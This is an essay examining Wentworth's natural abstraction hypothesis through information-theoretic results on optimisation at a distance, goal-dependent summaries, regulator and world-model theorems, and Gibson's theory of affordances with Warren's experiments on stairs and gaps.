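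Some planning methods separate local detail from information about the rest of the world. *A Blog about Influence* (2022) explains influence-based abstraction, which splits a large decision problem into a local problem and a prediction of how the rest of the world will influence it. The agent plans within the local problem, for example by reinforcement learning, and separately learns to predict the outside influence from data. Such an agent could track its immediate surroundings closely while using only a short description of everything else, but it may need to remember some of the local history to predict the influence.

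### Optimisation decreases with distance

Wentworth also proved a bound on how much an agent can steer distant things. Suppose a marble is equally likely to be in any of 16 slots in a box, and you tip and shake the box so that it ends up in one of the four slots on the lower side. You have halved the range of possibilities twice, which is two bits of optimisation. In general, the number of bits is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two probability distributions, one with the optimiser at work and one for comparison. For possible states m, it is

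D = Σ P(m | optimised) × log₂ [P(m | optimised) / P(m | comparison)]

The theorem is that D cannot increase from one layer to the next, assuming that only the optimiser differs between the two cases and the world beyond it works the same way in both. The proof calculates the joint divergence of two neighbouring layers in two ways. Calculated from the nearer layer, it equals that layer's D, because the step to the farther layer has the same probabilities in both cases. Calculated from the farther layer, it equals that layer's D plus a term that cannot be negative. The farther layer's D is therefore no larger than the nearer layer's.

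A reader pointed out that this is a textbook result closely related to the second law of thermodynamics. A familiar example is a tidied room becoming messy again.

The theorem, applied to the lock, supports the objection more than the reply. A locksmith who knows the code selects one key pattern out of 7,776, which is 12.9 bits of optimisation at the key compared with cutting one at random. A random key would have had a 1 in 7,776 chance of opening the lock, so the optimisation at the door is also 12.9 bits. The state of the door is still only one bit of information, but D measures how unlikely that state would have been without the locksmith's knowledge. If the lock jams one time in ten even with the right key, D drops to 11.3 bits at the door. An agent that steers a distant outcome strongly must therefore select its nearby actions at least as strongly.

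The figures depend on what the action is compared with. If the alternative is a person with the right key who tosses a coin over whether to use it, opening the door takes only one bit of optimisation. One reader imagined an online game that accepts 10,000 binary inputs a second. A player makes 36 million binary choices in an hour, so even a perfect player can only bring about outcomes that had at least a 1 in 2³⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ chance under random play. Another reader objected that a game without a player receives no key presses. Compared with that, pressing any key counts as infinite optimisation, so the bound rules out nothing. Wentworth leaves the choice of comparison open.

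A large effect does not break the bound either, because the bound limits only how precisely an agent can choose a distant outcome. Another reader suggested sending a remote server a few lines of code that start a superintelligence, which then optimises the whole world. This counts as fairly little optimisation, since someone typing at random has some small chance of producing the same lines. Three lines of 60 characters come to about 1,200 bits if each of the 95 printable characters is equally likely. Wentworth agreed, but added that the sender would need more bits to choose what the superintelligence aims at.

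The theorem does not explain where the agent gets the knowledge to select well. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, connect this selection to observation. They measure control by how much a controller reduces uncertainty about a system's state. They prove that each bit a controller observes about the system lets it reduce this uncertainty by at most one bit more than the best it could do without looking. In their simplest example, a system is in state 0 or 1, and the controller can leave it alone or flip it. If both states are equally likely, acting blindly does not reduce the uncertainty, while a controller that looks first can always put the system in a chosen state.

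They also show that a controller may need finer detail than its goal specifies. If small differences in a chaotic system double at every step, keeping its state within a range of one centimetre requires measurements to within half a centimetre.

Wentworth uses a different measure of influence. An agent receives a random goal, and its influence is the amount of information about the goal that an observer could recover from the outcome. By this measure, N bits of observation can be worth more than N bits of influence, although Wentworth conjectured roughly that they could not. Suppose a channel carries a message of a million bits, but only if the sender first enters a random 50-bit password. A sender who knows the password gets all million bits through, compared with about a billionth of a bit on average for one who doesn't. This does not contradict Touchette and Lloyd, who measure how narrow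 the range of results becomes, not how many different goals an agent could achieve. The password is a striking case for the objection from close work, because the sender needs those 50 bits to get the message through even though nobody at the far end needs them.

### The rejoinder that keys are copied

A defender of information at a distance can object that the lock is a poor example of near detail. A key keeps its shape for decades, and a later time counts as far away in Wentworth's sense. Locksmiths copy the shape into new keys, and they can write it down as a five-digit code and send it anywhere. So the code is nearly a conserved quantity of the kind the Telephone Theorem describes.

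Someone can also read the code from a distance. UC San Diego's *Keys Can be Copied From Afar, Jacobs School Computer Scientists Show* (2008) describes software that works out the depth of each cut from a photograph. The researchers put keys on a café table, photographed them with a telephoto lens from a roof 195 feet away, and recovered the information needed to make duplicates. The sound of a key sliding into a lock also reveals much of its shape. *Listen to Your Key* (Ramesh, Ramprasad and Han, 2020) infers the cuts from the time between clicks. In a simulation based on real recordings, this reduced more than 330,000 possible keys to three in the most frequent case. Uncertainty fell from about 18.3 bits to 1.6, so the sound revealed roughly 17 bits.

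This rejoinder refutes the simple claim that information about a key's code never leaves the doorway. It also explains well why people have a general concept of a key's code. Wentworth made a similar point about trees. If only one tree were left after the destruction of the Earth, most of its genetic sequence would carry no information about anything far away. But as long as there are many genetically similar trees, the sequence they share can be a natural abstraction. He added that people can have a concept of such a summary, and reason about it, without working out its contents. Similarly, locks all over the world have pins and codes, so a locksmith can learn about codes in one town and use the concept in another, but has to find out the particular code 13264 on the spot.

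This defence could cover the cook too, since butter browns in much the same way in every kitchen. But it changes what "information at a distance" means. The original criterion concerns what this pan of butter reveals about things far from it. The defence relies on what many pans have in common, which is closer to the later idea of a natural latent. It also doesn't account for the cook's need to know the current state of the butter in this pan, which nobody will copy and which will be different in a minute.

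Durability also doesn't explain why locksmiths ignore the scratches on the head of a key. The scratches can last as long as the cuts, and a telephoto lens might pick them up just as well. Locksmiths record and copy the cuts because the cuts open the door. Wentworth accepts that an otherwise unnatural abstraction can become natural if sufficiently influential agents use it, because it then helps predict things far away. Key codes seem to have spread partly in this way. People first needed the detail to open locks, and their copying then carried it further.

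## Whether the useful summary depends on the agent's goals

The locksmith's interest in the cuts on a key suggests that people's goals influence which details they track. Wentworth's predictive criterion does not include goals, so every agent in the same place should arrive at the same summary. If the useful summary varies with what an agent wants, two agents with the same surroundings and senses could still form different concepts.

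### One particle in a box of gas

Martín Soto, another alignment researcher, suggested to Wentworth in a written conversation that which summary is useful may depend on the agent's goals. Perhaps pressure seems a natural and useful way to describe a gas only because people care about large-scale patterns, and an agent that cared about the position of one particular particle would have no use for it.

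Wentworth answered that pressure would still be natural for that agent. If it observes the gas now and wants to predict where the particle will be later, then, as in the earlier box of gas, quantities such as pressure, temperature and volume carry all the information still available by that time, including any about the particle's position. He mentioned a loophole for an agent that wants to know something like the tenth digit of the position. No observation improves on a guess in that case, so the best summary is empty.

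Soto objected that pressure contains no information about where the particle is. In a gas at equilibrium the particle is equally likely to be anywhere in the box, whether the pressure is high or low.

Both are right, because they require different things of a summary. Pressure, temperature and volume are together sufficient, in that somebody who knows them has lost nothing that would help predict the particle's later position. But the size and shape of the box are sufficient too, so an agent interested only in this particle can forget the pressure. Wentworth's 2020 post focused mainly on the smallest sufficient summary, which does change with the goal here.

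The answer also depends on how much later the agent wants to find the particle. Wentworth's claim is about times that are "not too close together". In still air at room temperature, a nitrogen molecule typically drifts about 6 millimetres in any given direction in one second, so a molecule in the corner of a ten-centimetre box will almost certainly still be near that corner a second later. Information about its starting point largely fades within two minutes and is practically gone after five. An agent that cares about the next second should therefore track the particle's position, though it doesn't need extreme precision, while an agent that cares about the next hour has nothing to track except the box. Goals make more difference over short times because more information is still available.

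Wentworth added that agents cannot choose which quantities to track. Their observations determine what they can distinguish, and they can only choose to discard some of that information. Soto concluded that natural abstractions depend on the observer, since different senses make different distinctions available, and that they might also depend on goals if the summary has to serve one chosen target instead of everything the agent can observe. Wentworth agreed.

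### A board of 36 pixels

*Abstractions are not Natural* gives an example of two agents that have the same senses and differ only in their goals. They play a game on a 6 by 6 board of pixels, each of which starts black or white at random. The agent sees the whole board, moves a cursor one square at a time, and can flip the colour of the pixel under it. After a million steps it receives a score and the board resets.

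Agent A gets a point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. Agent B gets a point for every white pixel on the outer rim and every black pixel in the inner 4-by-4 square. Both must use short programs, so neither can list what to do at each of the 36 positions. A's program will probably contain something like the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and B's something like "outer rim" and "inner square".

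These concepts are unrelated. The middle square covers 8 of the 18 pixels in the top half and 8 of the 18 in the bottom half, so knowing which half a pixel is in gives no information about whether it is on the rim. The agents want the same colour for 18 pixels and opposite colours for the other 18.

A reader of the post proposed putting both agents on the same board. A would then find that some pixels it had turned black kept turning white again. To predict which ones, A would have to distinguish the rim from the middle, because the contested pixels are the rim of the top half and the middle of the bottom half. Knowing this would also help A score, since it could patrol those 18 pixels and return to each more often. The reader concluded that all four concepts are natural on the shared board, where each agent is part of the other's environment, although none is natural on a board without players.

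This is a good answer to the post's claim that agents need similar goals to share concepts. But A learns about the rim only because B already had a use for it, so this does not give two agents that never meet any reason to agree.

### How much information a goal needs

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (Kolchinsky and Wolpert, 2018) offers a way to measure this dependence. It defines semantic information as the information about its environment that a system needs to keep existing. A rock moved to a different field would last just as long, so any information its state carries about its surroundings is of no use to it. A bird that remembers where it hid its winter food would be more likely to die if it were moved to an unfamiliar forest.

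The measure compares what happens to the system with and without some of its information. It requires a timescale and a viability function V, which measures how well the system has maintained itself by the end of that time. Let X be the system's state at the start and Y the state of its environment. A function φ groups together some states of the environment, and the comparison scrambles X so that it no longer distinguishes between states in the same group. Semantic information is the least that the system can retain without any loss of viability:

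semantic information = min I(X; φ(Y)), over all φ for which V is as high as before

Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagine a system that has one bit of information about which of two places contains food and 1,000 bits that do not affect its survival. Only the bit about food is semantic information.

They chose survival because they wanted a measure that does not rely on a goal assigned from outside. The pixel game has an assigned goal, so its score can replace viability. To keep the calculation simple, we can assume that a fixed routine moves the cursor around the board and the agent only decides whether to flip each pixel. For each decision, the agent knows the pixel's position (log₂ 36 ≈ 5.17 bits) and its colour (1 bit).

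A needs only one of these 6.17 bits, namely whether the pixel has the wrong colour. It can treat a black pixel in the bottom half and a white pixel in the top half as the same without losing a point. B also needs one bit, but A's bit gives no information about it, because exactly half of the cases that are wrong for A are also wrong for B. An agent that kept only A's bit and then played for B's score would average 18 points out of 36, the same as an agent that flipped pixels at random.

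The game is also a small version of the objection from close work. When A has finished, the top half is black and the bottom half is white, whatever the board looked like at the start. The starting colours therefore carry no information about the final board, and a summary used only to predict the final board can discard them. But A needs all 36 bits of colour to get a perfect score reliably, and getting that score erases them from the board.

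A summary usually has to serve more than one purpose. Millidge (2021), in *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction*, allows for this by judging a summary against a set of queries, which are questions somebody wants to answer about the system. A summary "leaks" to the extent that answers based on it alone differ from the true ones, averaged over the queries. The label "top half" or "bottom half" leaks nothing for the query "which colour does A want here?", but for the same query about B it leaks 0.99 bits, which is all the information in the answer. In this theory, then, a summary is good only relative to some questions. Millidge also argues, on intuitive grounds, that many systems have natural abstractions that serve many different queries, because random processes preserve some kinds of information and destroy others. A few summaries may therefore be good for most of the questions that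 come up.

### Different subsets of one set

Wentworth's position is similar. He accepts that goals affect which concepts an agent uses, but only by selecting a subset of the environment's single discrete set of concepts.

"Discrete" means that no natural abstraction is arbitrarily close to another. People on an island near the equator may never need a concept of snow, but two people who both have an intuitive concept of snow should not have concepts that differ only slightly. Some people may distinguish several kinds of snow, and Wentworth expects each of these narrower concepts to be just as unambiguous. Discreteness would help explain why people learn words so quickly. It also leads to the prediction that weak or specialised agents should not have concepts spread over a continuous range.

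Wentworth also thinks capable agents can learn natural abstractions when they need them. Nobody tracks every object in the world, but he claims that people could learn basically any natural abstraction if it turned out to matter. Soto suggested that agents could do this by building tools. For example, an agent whose eyes cannot detect infrared light can build a thermal camera and come to think about heat almost as easily as if it had seen it directly. As agents build more such tools, differences that came from their original senses and goals should shrink.

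Soto had asked about goals because they could undermine the plan to find an AI system's concepts inside its network and use them to direct its planning. If goals reshape concepts, a system that acquired a strange goal during training, perhaps about tiny molecular patterns, might end up with concepts that the researchers could not understand. Wentworth replied that the systems worth worrying about will be generally intelligent and will probably already track the most broadly relevant abstractions, including most general properties of humans, though not necessarily the properties of particular humans. Wentworth added that people could learn the concept of the molecular pattern once they paid attention to it.

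The pixel board does not have the structure that this reply assumes. There are 2³⁶ ways to choose a target colour for each pixel, and any of them could be a scoring rule. Each rule has 36 neighbours that differ from it by one pixel, and nothing about the board favours "top half" over "top half except for one corner". Wentworth could fairly answer that the pixels are independent, so the board contains no patterns for a natural abstraction to capture. The game would then show that goals determine the concepts in a world without structure, which is compatible with his view of the real world.

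Another exchange below Soto's conversation was about the idea that natural abstractions are the ones useful for many goals. Soto thought that counting goals was not enough to identify them, because for any way of dividing up the possible states, one can construct just as many goals that it helps with. On the pixel board, for example, the division into top and bottom is exactly as useful as any other division into two groups of 18, averaged over all 2³⁶ scoring rules. To say that some summaries are useful for most goals, one has to assume that some goals are more likely than others.

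Wentworth's loophole about the tenth digit provides part of what is missing. If no agent can predict or influence something, goals about it cannot shape anyone's concepts, which removes many goals from the count. Goals about nearby things still count, because an agent can both see and change those things.

### Goals that arrive late

Wentworth's argument that general agents need many abstractions comes from *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021). The title refers to a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby with the slogan that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator, such as a thermostat, keeps an outcome under control. According to Wentworth, Conant and Ashby proved only that the output of the simplest optimal regulator depends on the system's state and nothing else. A device that merely copied the state to its output could count as a model by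 that standard. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) adds that such results may describe only a regulator's behavior, not its internal structure.

In Wentworth's own version, which others have called the Gooder Regulator theorem, the agent has to store information before it knows what the information is for. It first receives data X about the state S of a system and stores a memory M. Later it receives data Y, which determine the game it is playing, and it chooses an action using only M and Y. An everyday example would be a board game in which the players learn how to win only late in the game.

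The proof has two parts. First, suppose that two observations, x and x′, would lead a rational observer to the same beliefs about the system, so that P(S | x) = P(S | x′). The best way to play is then the same after either observation, and a memory that distinguished them would waste space. Now suppose that x and x′ lead to different beliefs. If the possible games are varied enough, the best action differs in at least one of them, and an agent whose memory merged x with x′ would sometimes play that game badly. So the smallest memory that allows optimal play distinguishes two observations exactly when they justify different beliefs about S. This means M must encode the full probability distribution P(S | X).

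This conclusion requires optimal decisions, information that arrives in at least two rounds, a penalty for storing it, and a rich enough set of later games. "Rich enough" means that for every two observations that justify different beliefs, the best action differs in at least one later game.

A variant of the pixel game shows how richness affects the agent's memory. The agent sees the position and colour of one random pixel, and then the board disappears. It learns the scoring rule only afterwards, and must then decide whether to flip that pixel.

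| Rules that somebody might announce | What the agent has to remember | Bits (out of 6.17) |
|---|---|---|
| A's rule only | Whether the pixel is wrong for A | 1 |
| A's rule or B's rule | Whether it is wrong for A and whether it is wrong for B | 2 |
| Any rule with one target colour for each row | The row and the colour | 3.58 |
| Any rule with a target colour for each pixel | The exact position and the colour | 6.17 |

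As the possible goals become more varied, the agent's memory depends less on any one of them, which supports Wentworth's claim that general agents converge. But they converge on the complete description of the pixel, including its purely local details. The theorem applies to whatever S the games depend on, whether nearby or far away. If one possible game is to open a lock that the agent saw this morning, the smallest memory for optimal play must include all 12.9 bits of the lock's code.

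The theorem favours information at a distance only if the games that agents face depend mostly on far-reaching quantities. Wentworth gives a reason to think that many do, which is that gathering resources, information and general-purpose tools beforehand will probably help whatever the winning condition is. This is a plausible account of what agents will try to acquire, but it is less convincing as an account of what they need to know, because building and using a tool both involve attention to nearby details.

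### What an agent's choices reveal about its knowledge

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) reaches a related conclusion without any assumption about memory. It proves that if an agent does well enough at many different goals, an outsider can work out a model of its environment just by watching what it chooses. This world model is a set of estimates of the probability P that a given action in state s leads to state s′.

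The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and its probabilities do not change over time. The agent always sees the full current state, has at least two actions and never chooses at random. Its goals are sequences of up to n steps, such as "reach this state, then that one", or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The outsider's estimate P̂ then satisfies

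|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For an even chance and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.075 of the truth when n = 100 and within about 0.0075 when n = 10,000.

The outsider obtains the estimate by offering the agent either-or goals. Suppose a worn lock opens with some unknown probability each time the agent turns the key. The agent takes one action to bet that the lock will open at most k times in the next 100 tries, or another to bet that it will open more than k times. A competent agent bets on more than k when k is small and switches to the other bet as k grows. If it switches at around k = 70, the outsider can infer that the lock opens about 70% of the time. The agent could not choose well for every k without knowing this probability in some form.

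Richens and colleagues also trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. As the agents learned to handle longer goals, the average error of the extracted model fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that randomize their choices and to environments they see only in part, and shows that a much smaller collection of goals is enough.

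An agent may still know little about rare events. If P is one in a thousand, then with n = 100 and δ = 0.1 the bound is about 0.0047, almost five times P. An agent whose goals all concern the very next state may also be ignorant of the probabilities. Richens and colleagues prove that even if such an agent is optimal, its choices place no bound on any of the probabilities. Its choice of one key over another shows at most that the first key is no less likely to work, and the lock could still open nearly always or jam nearly always.

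The exemption applies only to knowledge of probabilities. Opening a door with a key is an immediate goal, but if the state includes the lock's code, the agent must still choose a different key for each of the 7,776 codes. It therefore has to take the pins into account, even though it doesn't need a world model in the theorem's sense.

For agents with longer goals, the theorem also counts against the idea that general agents need only distant summaries. The bound holds for each transition between states, including transitions that nobody further away would notice. The goals in the proof refer to the particular transition the outsider is asking about, so an agent that is general in this sense must be able to pursue goals about local events too. An agent that could pursue goals only about distant things might need less information.

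The theorem cannot determine how detailed the states should be, because the researcher chooses them. If a state records only whether the door is open or shut, even a perfect world model does not represent the pins. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) treats the parts of the world a model represents and the level of abstraction as practical choices that depend on what helps with prediction and decisions.

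### Many goals and two colours

Both theorems concern agents that perform at or near the best possible level. *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* (Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues, 2022) instead simulates agents that evolve under a severe limit on what they can perceive. It responds to the interface theory of perception, developed by Donald Hoffman and others, which holds that evolution leads animals to perceive how useful things are instead of what they are like. Suppose a frog's eggs die in water that is too salty or not salty enough. If laying eggs were all that mattered, the frog would do best to see both kinds of pool as the same colour, "bad", and the pools in between as "good". But if the frog also eats larvae that live in fresh water, it would be unable to tell the fresh pools, which have food, from the overly salty ones,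 which don't.

The simulations have 11 resources in a fixed order, and each agent sees every resource as either red or green. A task gives each resource a payoff. The agent knows the current task, works out which colour has the higher expected payoff, and picks a resource of that colour. It can choose a different colour from task to task, but it always sees a given resource as the same colour. Each simulation started with 1,000 random agents, which made 100 choices per generation for 1,500 generations. Agents with higher payoffs left more offspring, with occasional mutations.

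Berke and colleagues call a perceptual system veridical if one colour covers the low end of the order and the other covers the high end, with no mixing. With a single task, such a system became the most common one in only 8% of simulations. The figure rose to 12% with five tasks, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000. It also rose as the tasks became more different. With just two tasks, it was about 10% if the payoff curves were almost identical, 91% if they overlapped by about half, and 100% if they overlapped by about a tenth. Chance cannot explain these results, because only 22 of the 2,048 ways to colour 11 resources are veridical (the paper counts 24).

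Having more tasks changed which information these agents perceived, but not how much. An agent that sees the first five resources as red and the other six as green gets 0.99 bits of information about which resource is in front of it, out of a possible 3.46. A non-veridical pattern of three red, five green and three red gives exactly the same amount. With more tasks, agents with different histories came to keep nearly the same bit. In the simulations with 2,000 tasks, 82% of the final agents split the order as evenly as possible, into five and six.

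This is good evidence that varied goals and limited capacity together lead to shared summaries, but it depends on two assumptions. The first is that payoffs vary smoothly, so neighbouring resources are worth similar amounts. Berke and colleagues expect that if payoffs varied randomly, no way of seeing would have an advantage, which is the situation on the pixel board when any scoring rule is possible. The second assumption is that goals cannot alter perception. They note that this is controversial, and that the interface theory could survive if the world looked different each time an animal's goal changed.

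The simulations do not show that the shared summary captures what matters at a distance. The frog with two goals needs to see how salty a nearby pool is, but that saltiness may not affect anything a mile away. Having more goals brings the frog's perception closer to a real property of something nearby.

### Remembering the detail or looking again

Richens and colleagues mention the roboticist Rodney Brooks's old proposal that the world is its own best model. A robot that can always look does not need to store a description of what is in front of it. Their theorem does not contradict this part of the idea, because their agent sees the full state at every step and so never has to remember a lock's code. But the agent must know in advance how the lock will respond to each key, since looking at the pins does not reveal what they do.

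The Gooder Regulator theorem assumes the opposite, that the agent cannot look at the first data again, so its agent has to store the code itself. Real agents are often somewhere in between. A caretaker responsible for 100 locks would need 1,292 bits, or 500 digits, to remember all their codes. That is too much for most people to memorize, but a phone can store it in under 200 bytes. Someone who can walk back and measure a lock in a few minutes has little reason to memorize or store its code. So how much near detail an agent stores depends on how easily it can store that detail and how easily it can return, as well as on its goals.

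In all these cases, an agent with a wider range of goals has more reason to know about nearby details. If limited memory forces it to discard particular values, it does best to keep whatever serves the most goals, which will often be something that matters far away. But it still needs the concept of a pin, in case a later goal depends on one.

This is a problem for the claim that agents draw their concepts from a single set. Wentworth says that capable agents can pick up any natural abstraction when they need it, and the same ability lets them pick up concepts of nearby detail. Either those concepts belong to the set, which then contains more than the information about each object that reaches distant things, or capable agents regularly use concepts from outside the set. Wentworth could reply that they belong because locks everywhere have pins, but then they would be in the set because they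 recur, not because of distance.

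## Affordances: concepts defined by what a body can do

Two agents with the same goal may need different concepts if they have different bodies. An adult and a toddler can both want to get onto a garden wall, but only the adult can step up onto it. James J. Gibson, an American psychologist who studied vision, invented the word "affordance" for what an object or place allows a particular kind of body to do, such as climb it, grasp it or sit on it. In *The Theory of Affordances*, a chapter of his 1979 book, he argues that affordances are what people and other animals normally perceive. People can pick out a thing's colour, size or shape if an experimenter asks them to, but they usually attend to what they can do with it.

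One of his examples is support. An animal can stand on a surface that is roughly level, flat, large and rigid. Physicists could measure all four properties in standard units, but how large and rigid the surface must be depends on the animal's size and weight, so a pond supports a water bug but not a horse. If the surface is also knee-high, it is a seat, and knee-high is lower for a child than for an adult. A person can grasp a five-inch cube but not a ten-inch one, because two opposite sides have to fit within the span of the hand.

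Affordances are relative to the animal, but Gibson held that they are also real. Kurt Koffka, a Gestalt psychologist, had argued that a postbox attracts people only when they have a letter to post. Gibson agreed that the attraction comes and goes, but he held that the postbox always affords posting letters, and that people know where the nearest one is even when they have nothing to send. So an affordance depends on the perceiver's body, and in this case on a postal service, but not on what the perceiver currently wants. The entry on affordances in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives the example of an apple, which affords eating to a person who isn't hungry but not to a cat. By contrast, the concepts of the two agents on the pixel board came entirely from their scoring rules. A person's goals matter at a later stage, when they influence which few of the thousands of affordances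 around the person stand out as "invitations" to act.

Gibson's starting point is almost the opposite of Wentworth's. Wentworth begins with physical variables in a causal graph and tries to derive concepts from them without mentioning any animal. In *The Meaningful Environment*, another chapter of the same book, Gibson argues that if people perceived only what physicists describe, they would have to add all the meaning themselves, whereas if they perceive the world as it is for an animal of their kind, they can discover meaning there.

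### Dispositions or relations

Gibson did not settle what kind of thing an affordance is, and his followers have disagreed about it ever since. In 1981 Michael Turvey and colleagues defined affordances as dispositions of objects. A disposition is a property that appears only under the right conditions, as fragility does when somebody strikes a pane of glass. They paired each affordance with a matching property of the animal, which they called an effectivity. When an animal able to climb meets a climbable ledge in the right circumstances, it climbs. OECS describes this as the standard view behind most experiments. In 2003 the philosopher Anthony Chemero proposed that affordances are instead relations between an animal's abilities and features of its situation. On this view, being climbable is like being taller than someone, which is not a property of either person alone.

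Suppose Maria can step up onto a 70-centimetre ledge, but one morning she tries and falls. A disposition always shows itself when its partner is present and the circumstances are right, so on Turvey's definition something must have been missing, such as dry stone or a rested leg. Chemero objects that an animal can have an ability and still sometimes fail when using it. For him, the ledge afforded climbing to Maria that morning even though she fell.

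The two definitions also differ on whether the same ledge was climbable before any animal could climb it. If climbability is a disposition, it was. *Chemero 2009 chapter 7 affordances etc* (2011), a blog post that defends this view, compares affordances to the solubility of salt. Salt is soluble because of the electrical properties of its ions, which persist whether or not there is water nearby, and the physical properties behind affordances likewise existed before there were organisms. If climbability is a relation, the ledge could not have been climbable until there was an animal for it to be related to.

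Lobo, Heras-Escribano and Travieso (2018), in *The History and Philosophy of Ecological Psychology*, see a problem for Chemero too. Chemero treats affordances as normative, meaning an animal can do better or worse at using them, and they think this conflicts with Gibson's idea that natural laws connect affordances to what reaches the senses. *Affordances as Properties of the Animal-Environment System* rejects Turvey's definition in favor of a third view, that affordances belong to the animal and its environment together, not to either one alone.

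Turvey's definition is the easiest to combine with the natural abstraction hypothesis, because it treats affordances as properties of the world that exist independently of any mind. But it gives the ledge a separate disposition for every possible body, including bodies that no animal has ever had, and the physics of the ledge gives no reason to form a concept of one disposition rather than another. *Affordances and their ontological core* separates specific affordances, which are tied to one agent, from general ones, which do not depend on individual agents. Using general affordances such as "climbable by people" greatly reduces the number of dispositions to consider, but "climbable by people" still refers to a kind of body.

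### Stairs measured in legs

In 1984 the psychologist William Warren published a study of whether people judge stairs in proportion to their own legs. He showed steps of different heights to a group of short men and a group of tall men, who judged which ones they could climb. As Lobo and colleagues explain, each height appeared several times, and Warren looked for the critical height, which a man judged climbable half the time. The tall men's critical height was greater in centimetres, but in both groups it was about 0.88 of leg length. That is about 70 centimetres for someone with 80-centimetre legs and 84 centimetres for someone with 95-centimetre legs.

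Warren also had a mechanical model of where the limit should be:

critical height = leg length + upper leg − lower leg

This could come from the geometry of a person standing on one straight leg, with the other foot on the step and that knee folded as far as it will go. The hip is one leg length above the floor. Its height above the step is the length of the lower leg minus the length of the thigh, because the thigh folds back down from the knee. The step's height is the first distance minus the second. If the lower leg is 56% of the leg's length and the thigh is 44%, the formula gives exactly 0.88 leg lengths.

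Warren also looked for the best step height. He measured the energy that men used to climb stairs with different step heights and found that climbing was most efficient when each step was about 0.26 of leg length. When men judged stairs by sight, they preferred nearly the same proportion. *Reaching conceptual stability by re-articulating empirical and theoretical work on affordances* lists similar later experiments, which asked people whether they could catch an object, cross a ditch or pass under a barrier.

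The two groups differed mainly in size, so the study is good evidence that people scale their judgements to their bodies. It is weaker evidence for Gibson's claim that they perceive the affordance itself, because a man who estimated the step's height in centimetres and compared it with what he knew about his legs would have given the same answers.

### Seeing that a gap is wide enough

Gibson thought that light contains enough information to make such a calculation unnecessary. In a room full of fog, light reaches the eyes from every direction but carries no information about the walls. When the fog clears, the surfaces reflect light differently, in a pattern that depends on how they are laid out. If some feature of that pattern corresponds to an affordance, a perceiver could respond to the feature without first building a description of the room and working out what the room permits.

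In *Information is where you find it*, Warren describes finding such a feature with Suzanne Whang. They asked large and small adults to walk through gaps of various widths. The large adults began turning their shoulders at wider gaps than the small adults did, but both groups began when the gap was about 1.3 times their shoulder width. When people only judged whether they could walk straight through, the boundary was 1.16 shoulder widths for both groups. They therefore judged that they could walk straight through some gaps that were narrow enough to make them turn, which Warren thinks may be due to slightly different instructions.

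The feature is a ratio of two angles. Let α be the angle from the horizon down to the foot of the gap, and let β be half the angle that the gap spans from side to side. Then

gap width / eye height = 2 tan β / tan α

The distance to the gap cancels out, because moving further away reduces both tangents in the same proportion. Shoulder width is about a quarter of eye height, so the boundary of 1.16 shoulder widths is about 0.29 eye heights. Someone who has learned this number through practice can tell whether a gap is passable without knowing its width, its distance or their own shoulder width in any unit.

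To test whether people use this ratio, Warren and Whang secretly raised the floor behind a screen through which observers looked at the gap. This made α smaller, so the ratio corresponded to a wider gap than the real one. Observers judged narrower gaps to be passable, and their boundary was still 0.29 of the apparent eye height. If an observer's eyes are 160 centimetres above the ground, a hidden rise of 20 centimetres should move the boundary from 46 centimetres to 41. This result is harder to explain if observers estimate the gap accurately and then make a comparison, though an estimate that used the same angles would have the same error.

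### Objections to direct perception

In *How direct is visual perception?*, Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981) made the best-known philosophical objection, arguing that "picking up" a property explains nothing unless there is a limit on which properties a perceiver can pick up. Without a limit, one could explain how an expert recognises a forged signature by saying that the expert picks up the property of being forged. In their view, the eye detects a property of the light. Perceiving a surface requires inference from that property, and perceiving that something is edible requires further inference.

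Turvey, Shaw and colleagues replied the same year that these critics had accepted that direct perception of affordances would be possible if light lawfully specified them. That left the question of whether such laws exist. Turvey's side defended laws that hold within an animal's surroundings rather than everywhere in the universe. The gap ratio is a plausible example. It works because gravity keeps people and obstacles on the same ground, so it doesn't help a flying bee.

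Mistakes are another difficulty. Gibson discusses a man who mistakes a closed glass door for an open doorway and walks into it. If clean glass and empty air send nearly the same light to the eye, that light does not seem to specify which is there. Gibson answers that the information was missing or misleading, and that a little dirt on the glass would have prevented the mistake.

Warren replies that a pattern only has to be reliable where the animal lives. The African electric fish *Gnathonemus petersii* produces a weak electric field and can sense objects up to 12 centimetres away by how they distort the field. Each object casts an electric "shadow" on the fish's skin, and the ratio of the shadow's slope to its peak indicates distance almost regardless of the object's size, shape or material. Metal spheres are an exception. A sphere at 3 centimetres produces the same ratio as a cube at 4.5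 centimetres, and fish trained to approach the nearer of two objects misjudged the sphere as farther away than it was. Perfect metal spheres are rare in the rivers where these fish live, so the error does them little harm.

Favela adds that illusions stop being a problem for direct perception once we consider perceiving and acting together, since animals explore what they see. Exploring would help the man at the door if he put out a hand. It worked less well for the infants whom Eleanor Gibson and Richard Walk tested on the "visual cliff", a sturdy sheet of glass that extends over a drop. Many of the infants patted the glass and so had evidence that it would hold them, but they still would not crawl onto it.

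Critics can also object, as Warren anticipates, that relying on a regularity of one's habitat amounts to having prior knowledge of it. This dispute matters little for the natural abstraction hypothesis, because people learn about the gap in relation to their own shoulders whether they perceive directly that it is passable or infer it.

### From bodies to concepts

Gibson's theory suggests an argument against the idea that concepts are summaries of what matters far away:

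1. Agents have concepts because concepts help them act.
2. Which actions an agent can perform, and how they turn out, depends on its body.
3. So the distinctions that help an agent most depend partly on its body.
4. A summary defined without reference to any body may leave out those distinctions.
5. So an agent's concepts need not match any such summary.

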